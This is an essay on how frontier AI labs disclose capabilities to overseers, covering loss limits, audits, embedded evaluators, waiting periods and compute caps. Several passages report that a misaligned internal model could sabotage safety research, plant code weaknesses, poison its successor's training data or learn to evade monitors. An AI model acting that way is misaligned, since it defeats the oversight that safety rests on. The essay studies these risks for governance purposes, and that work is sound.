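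### How late or softened reports do harm

Overseers need to hear about dangerous capabilities early because defences take time to build. Suppose software companies need six months to prepare for a model that is very good at attacking computer systems, and a less careful rival will have a similar model eight months after the first lab does. If the first lab reports its model at once, the companies will be ready two months before the rival's model arrives, but if it waits three months, until its model is ready to sell, they will be ready a month after.

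A model used only inside a lab can still be dangerous. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that a misaligned model working on AI research could manipulate safety studies, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data. Overseers would want to know how long such a model works without supervision and how much of its work a person checks.

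Some of these figures are worrying only in combination. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lab that lets AI make more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work. If the lab published only the increase in AI decisions, readers might take it as a sign of productivity.

The speed-up of research is the hardest of these facts to see from outside because public benchmarks can't reveal it, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. Anthropic reports there that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic warns that both figures probably overstate the gain. A less candid lab could quote the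 genuine eightfold figure to investors and the equally genuine fourfold figure to regulators.

OpenAI's loss figures show how late such information can reach outsiders. Cotra and Denain date the bend in the curve to February 2026, and OpenAI did not publish the figures until 22 November. Nobody could have been sure of a new trend in February, but OpenAI could watch it develop months before outsiders could.

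A softened report can do as much harm as a late one. Suppose missing a real warning is five times as costly as acting on a false one. An overseer should then act once the chance of being over the threshold exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+5} \approx 17\%$$

If the estimate is 1.97 and the standard error is 0.3, as assumed earlier, there is a 46% chance that the true value is above Anthropic's threshold of 2, so the overseer should act. Someone who read only the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", might guess that the chance is 10% and do nothing.

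### When withholding is reasonable

Labs have some good reasons for keeping these facts from the public. A detailed account of how a lab monitors its models would help attackers avoid the monitors, and a misaligned model might learn from it too. If a lab described how an internal model relates to earlier ones, rivals could learn about a new training run long before the model's release. In Ding's model, rewarding public warnings can also make rivals speed up, though a confidential channel to defenders reduces this effect.

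Most of these are reasons not to tell everyone, and they apply much less to telling a regulator or an evaluator who can keep a secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* therefore recommends publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to trusted third parties. It also mentions that admitting models work with little human oversight could attract unwelcome scrutiny. This is a worse reason for silence, because the disclosure is meant to allow that scrutiny.

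### What companies did after Sarbanes-Oxley

Requiring more honest reports can also change what companies do. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The law made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, required checks on internal controls and created a body to inspect auditors.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, compared how American companies managed their earnings before and after the Act, using data from 1987 to 2005. To measure accounting choices, they estimated discretionary accruals, much as Tucker and Zarowin did. To measure real management, they followed Roychowdhury and looked for unusually low operating cash flow, high production costs and low discretionary spending. For spending, they estimated

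$$\frac{D_t}{A_{t-1}} = k_1\frac{1}{A_{t-1}} + k_2\frac{S_{t-1}}{A_{t-1}} + \varepsilon_t$$

for each industry and year, where $D_t$ is spending on items such as research and advertising, $A_{t-1}$ is the previous year's assets and $S_{t-1}$ is the previous year's sales. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and similar companies would spend $20 million. If it spends $16 million, $\varepsilon_t$ is −0.04, which suggests that it may have cut spending to raise its profit.

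Earnings management through accruals rose until 2002 and then fell, while real management fell before the Act and rose after it. After the Act, companies that barely met an earnings target relied less on accruals and more on real management than similar companies had before it.

The study has no comparison group of companies that the Act didn't affect. The scandals and the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, could have made auditors stricter without any new law. But the shift makes sense in either case, because a manager who can no longer adjust an estimate can still cut the research budget. That does more damage to the company, so investors may get more reliable accounts of a business that is run worse.

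### Could the same thing happen with limits on loss?

Pachocki proposed in November that labs agree not to push pretraining loss below certain levels until they meet a specified milestone for understanding and monitoring AI. A lab under such a limit would have the same kind of choice as a company after Sarbanes-Oxley.

A lab facing a limit on pretraining loss could put more work into reinforcement learning, which that loss doesn't measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's reply to Pachocki that a loss limit would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A loss limit could therefore push labs towards a riskier way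 of making the same progress.

Labs could also manage the loss directly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but if it gave zero probability to every fragment containing a Z, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. In a less obvious version, the model gives each of those fragments a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. If one fragment in a thousand contains a Z, the average loss rises by about 0.001 × 115, or 0.115, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's chart.

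A lab could also change its reported loss by changing how its model splits text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per fragment. A lab that wanted to keep its loss above a limit could use fewer fragments. Measuring loss per character would remove this loophole, but it would not supply the missing Z.

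Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to see whether hidden abilities appear. They concede that it can be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a lab might switch to predicting several fragments of text at once because that works better, and the model's loss could get worse as a side effect.

Labs would also probably keep finding better training methods that the limit stops them from using. If the limit ended, or one lab broke it, these methods could produce a sudden jump. The rule would therefore help labs build up the equivalent of a cookie-jar reserve in accounting. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, because even a temporary delay gives people time and the standard could improve as gaming came to light. They would much prefer one that also restricted the search for new methods.

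A limit on training compute has similar weaknesses, since labs can instead improve their algorithms or train a small model on a large one's outputs. Cohen, Dey and Lys's work is a reason to watch several measures at once, so that labs have fewer ways to shift effort to something unmeasured. Kaplan proposes tracking three measures alongside loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

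### Fixed tests and explained revisions

The easiest reform would be for labs to state in advance which tests they will run, how many times, and with which harness and effort level. Each launch post would give the average of those runs next to any higher score the lab wants to advertise. If a lab changed a published score, it would have to give the date, the old figure and the reason.

Under such a rule, OpenAI would have published its own list for GPT-6 Astra, in place of Forlini's comparison of archived web pages. The rule should also require labs to say whether they rechecked the scores that favoured them. A lab that rechecks only unfavourable results can log every correction accurately and still end up with biased scores, as could have happened with Anthropic's staff survey.

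A lab could get around the rule by trying ten checkpoints in private and naming the best one for the official test. To prevent this, the rule would have to require labs to register the checkpoint before testing it, or to let an evaluator see every run. Labs would also train harder for whichever tests the protocol named, so somebody would have to keep replacing those tests. No general rule requires any of this yet, though OpenAI keeps a dated log for its system cards and ARC Prize reports scores from two harnesses.

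### Laws on internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that labs report benchmark scores for their internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Labs would also report the share of internal computing those models use and describe how long the models work without human direction. The proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the lab, even if customers can use it too, so a lab couldn't avoid reporting on a model by selling limited access to it.

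The phrase "major update" leaves a loophole, because a lab could call every change minor, report on schedule and still get ahead of its last report. At the long-run pace of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, a model can gain about 7 points in 90 days, slightly more than the gap between Anthropic's internal and released models in November.

Two existing sets of rules cover part of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI and send the state a summary, normally every three months. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

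The maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. The good-faith exception is reasonable, but it would also protect most statements like "not yet by a factor of 2", which accurately described Anthropic's best guess. The duty to publish a report before releasing a model applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that, so the duty may not cover them.

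The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but labs can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, including how they use the model to develop other models. They must also arrange for qualified outside evaluators to test the model. The report is due before the lab puts the model on the European market, so a lab could use the model internally for months before reporting on it. Neither the code nor SB 53 specifies which facts about internal use a lab must report or publish, so two labs could both comply and tell overseers very different things.

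Illinois goes further in one respect, because its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

### Who can edit an embedded evaluator's report?

An embedded evaluator can see runs, logs and models that a lab would never publish. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues note that they couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

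Both labs have since agreed to longer arrangements. Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

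These terms are much better than no access, but each lets a lab influence the public report. Grounds for redaction can be narrow and still cover most of the important evidence, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed. A delay matters more when models improve quickly, because after three months a report may describe a model that the lab has already replaced. An agreed scope can leave out the question the lab least wants asked. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a conclusion without being told to.

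Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and see whatever the lab's own risk staff can see. A lab that refused a request would have to explain why. The lab couldn't redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the redactions affected the report's conclusions. If the lab didn't deal with a serious concern, the evaluator could take it to the board, and eventually to the government.

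Evaluators could add a sentence saying whether the hidden evidence makes the risk look higher or lower, which rivals would find very hard to exploit. Readers of METR's October report had to guess this. A maximum publication delay, fixed in advance, would also stop a lab from holding a bad report until after a launch or a share sale.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported this month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors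 must check.

An audit of internal controls usually checks whether a company has a process and follows it. Such an audit would catch a lab that never logged its test runs, but it might miss one that logged every run and then published the most flattering one, because that lab would have followed its process. The standards would limit managed reporting more if they required auditors to compare the published figures with the full log.

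The companies will also presumably pay their auditors, as companies do in finance. Sarbanes-Oxley barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made the partner in charge of each audit step aside after five years. AI auditing has no equivalent rules yet, and few organisations have the skills to audit a lab, so a lab may struggle to find an auditor that doesn't also want to sell it other services.

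### What securities law covers

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its statements about its models carry a legal risk that its system cards alone never did. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, covers false statements about important facts and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence doesn't break this rule, so a listed lab that never mentions an internal model is usually safe. But a lab risks breaking the rule if it calls a released model the best it has ever built while using a much better one internally.

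Warnings can also mislead. In 2021, an appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over filings that described a risk as hypothetical when it had allegedly already occurred. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for faster research. That wording could have been misleading if Anthropic had already concluded that it met the threshold, but nothing public shows that it had.

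Regulation Fair Disclosure limits selective disclosure. If a listed company gives an investor or analyst important private information, it generally has to tell the public as well. The rule exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so it doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing an internal model to evaluators. The rule doesn't apply to OpenAI while it is private, although the fraud rule covers private share sales too.

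Securities law has much larger penalties than SB 53, but it protects investors. A court asks whether a fact would matter to someone buying shares, and a capability that threatens the public may hardly affect the share price. Investors may welcome the acceleration that worries a safety regulator. The law also encourages companies to publish long lists of vaguely worded risks, which protect them in court but make it harder to see which risks are real.

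Ordinary liability for harm could fill part of the gap. Amodei argues that complying with AI regulation shouldn't shield a company from being sued, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage approvingly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under that rule, a lab that wrote a misleading risk report would still be responsible if its model did the damage the report had played down. But a lawsuit would come too late to give overseers the information they need before the harm occurs.

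### Reporting to governments in confidence

Confidential reports to governments avoid many of the objections to publication. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect figures on high-stakes decisions that AI makes, on incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, and on how labs divide their computing power and research spending. Governments could then publish totals for the whole industry.

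Publishing only combined figures may not hide each lab's figure when there are only a few labs. If three labs spend an average of 40% of their compute on AI research and one of them knows its own figure is 55%, it can work out that the other two average 32.5%. With two labs, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. A government could publish a range instead, or wait a few months before publishing.

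The bigger weakness is that nobody outside the government can check a confidential report. A lab could send officials the same softened wording it gives the public, and a small agency might not notice. California's quarterly summaries already go through a confidential channel, but the labs write them. Confidential reporting would work much better if an embedded evaluator also signed the report or attached a disagreement. The evaluator could then include evidence it has to leave out of its public version.

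### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an early outline of a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a lab couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

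Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For the first 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of ...", it won't use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future ones. Reuters reports that this period could lengthen over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment in full and considers it hopelessly inadequate.

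Each part of that sentence leaves some discretion. A lab could use an unfinished checkpoint before training ends, which is plausible because Anthropic has described Mythos as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A lab could also decide that a model doesn't advance the frontier, or describe a project as safety research. There is no sign that Anthropic intends to do any of this, but a law would have to work for labs that did.

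Another problem with Amodei's proposed law is that it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose regulators take that to mean at least 3 points on a capability index. A lab with a 6-point gain could introduce it internally as three 2-point updates and never have to wait, so the rule would reward smoothing. Regulators could fix this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its waiting period, not with the previous update.

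Even without gaming, the delays are modest:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |

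The superintelligence estimates come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The others are medians from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Both use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also assume the lab applies the rule throughout the period when AI takes over research. The waits have a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

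The first row is the most relevant to how labs report their progress. Anthropic's six-week pause is three times as long as its 14-day wait, but Lifland estimates that it slows progress much less, because the company can keep doing research while the training run is paused. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the pause's effect a little. The pause may still have been valuable for security work.

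### Should the public get a model before it builds the next one?

Patel proposes amending Amodei's waiting period so that a lab would have to make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Thousands of people would then be testing the model during the wait, whereas Amodei's version would let the lab wait without telling anyone outside that the model exists.

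The rule would also reverse the incentive to hold models back. A lab that kept its best model secret would have to use a weaker one for its research, which would slow it down. This would limit the gap overseers should care about most, between public models and those that do the most dangerous work.

One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that if a lab can't trust a model with the public, it shouldn't trust it to develop the next generation of AI. That reply is weaker when the worry is misuse. A model that would help a determined terrorist make a weapon could be fairly safe among a few hundred vetted researchers, whose work doesn't require the filters that stop the terrorist.

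Labs could also comply in name only by charging a huge price, allowing each customer only a few questions a day, or releasing a version with most of its abilities blocked. Patel would let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, to keep foreign rivals from benefiting, but then outsiders couldn't test the ability that matters most for the rule. Embedded evaluators would have to test the unrestricted version. The law would also need to define what counts as a release, perhaps by requiring the same underlying model and a minimum capacity for customers.

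### What counts as "capabilities activities"?

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that labs spend on making AI more capable. Each lab would log all its compute, sort it into categories such as serving customers, safety work and capabilities research, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them. In a summary of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, much longer than the waiting periods would.

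Compute is a good target for audits because it runs on physical chips that auditors can count. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures that the company wants outside evaluators to monitor: compute allocation, the share of research done by AI, and the oversight of AI agents. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But auditors can't tell from a chip count what the work on those chips was for.

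A project to stop a coding model from cheating on its tests is safety research, but it also produces a better coding model. If a lab has to cut its capabilities work from 64% of its compute to 15%, it has a strong reason to emphasise the safety side of such projects. Companies in China did something similar when the government offered tax cuts to firms whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending firms reported.

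Dean and Larsen would classify any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Labs would publish descriptions of about 30 projects outside that category, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If 10% of the compute outside the category were mislabelled, the chance of a sample missing all of it would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 55%, but 26 samples a year would almost certainly include some of it. Recognising a mislabelled project from the lab's own description would be harder than sampling one.

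Dean and Larsen also want labs to publish the figures in documents that carry penalties for false reporting. Labs could start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later include the figures in financial filings, where executives would be liable for them. With extra auditing, Dean and Larsen think the error could stay at around 6% even if labs tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a lab with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

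Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, design a definition that should still work when companies reframe their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities work escape, and they largely ignore activities that need little compute. They reject the definition that would be hardest to game, which counts everything a lab does, because labs could then no longer use their remaining compute to improve safety or serve the public. But they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development if the boundaries proved too hard to police.
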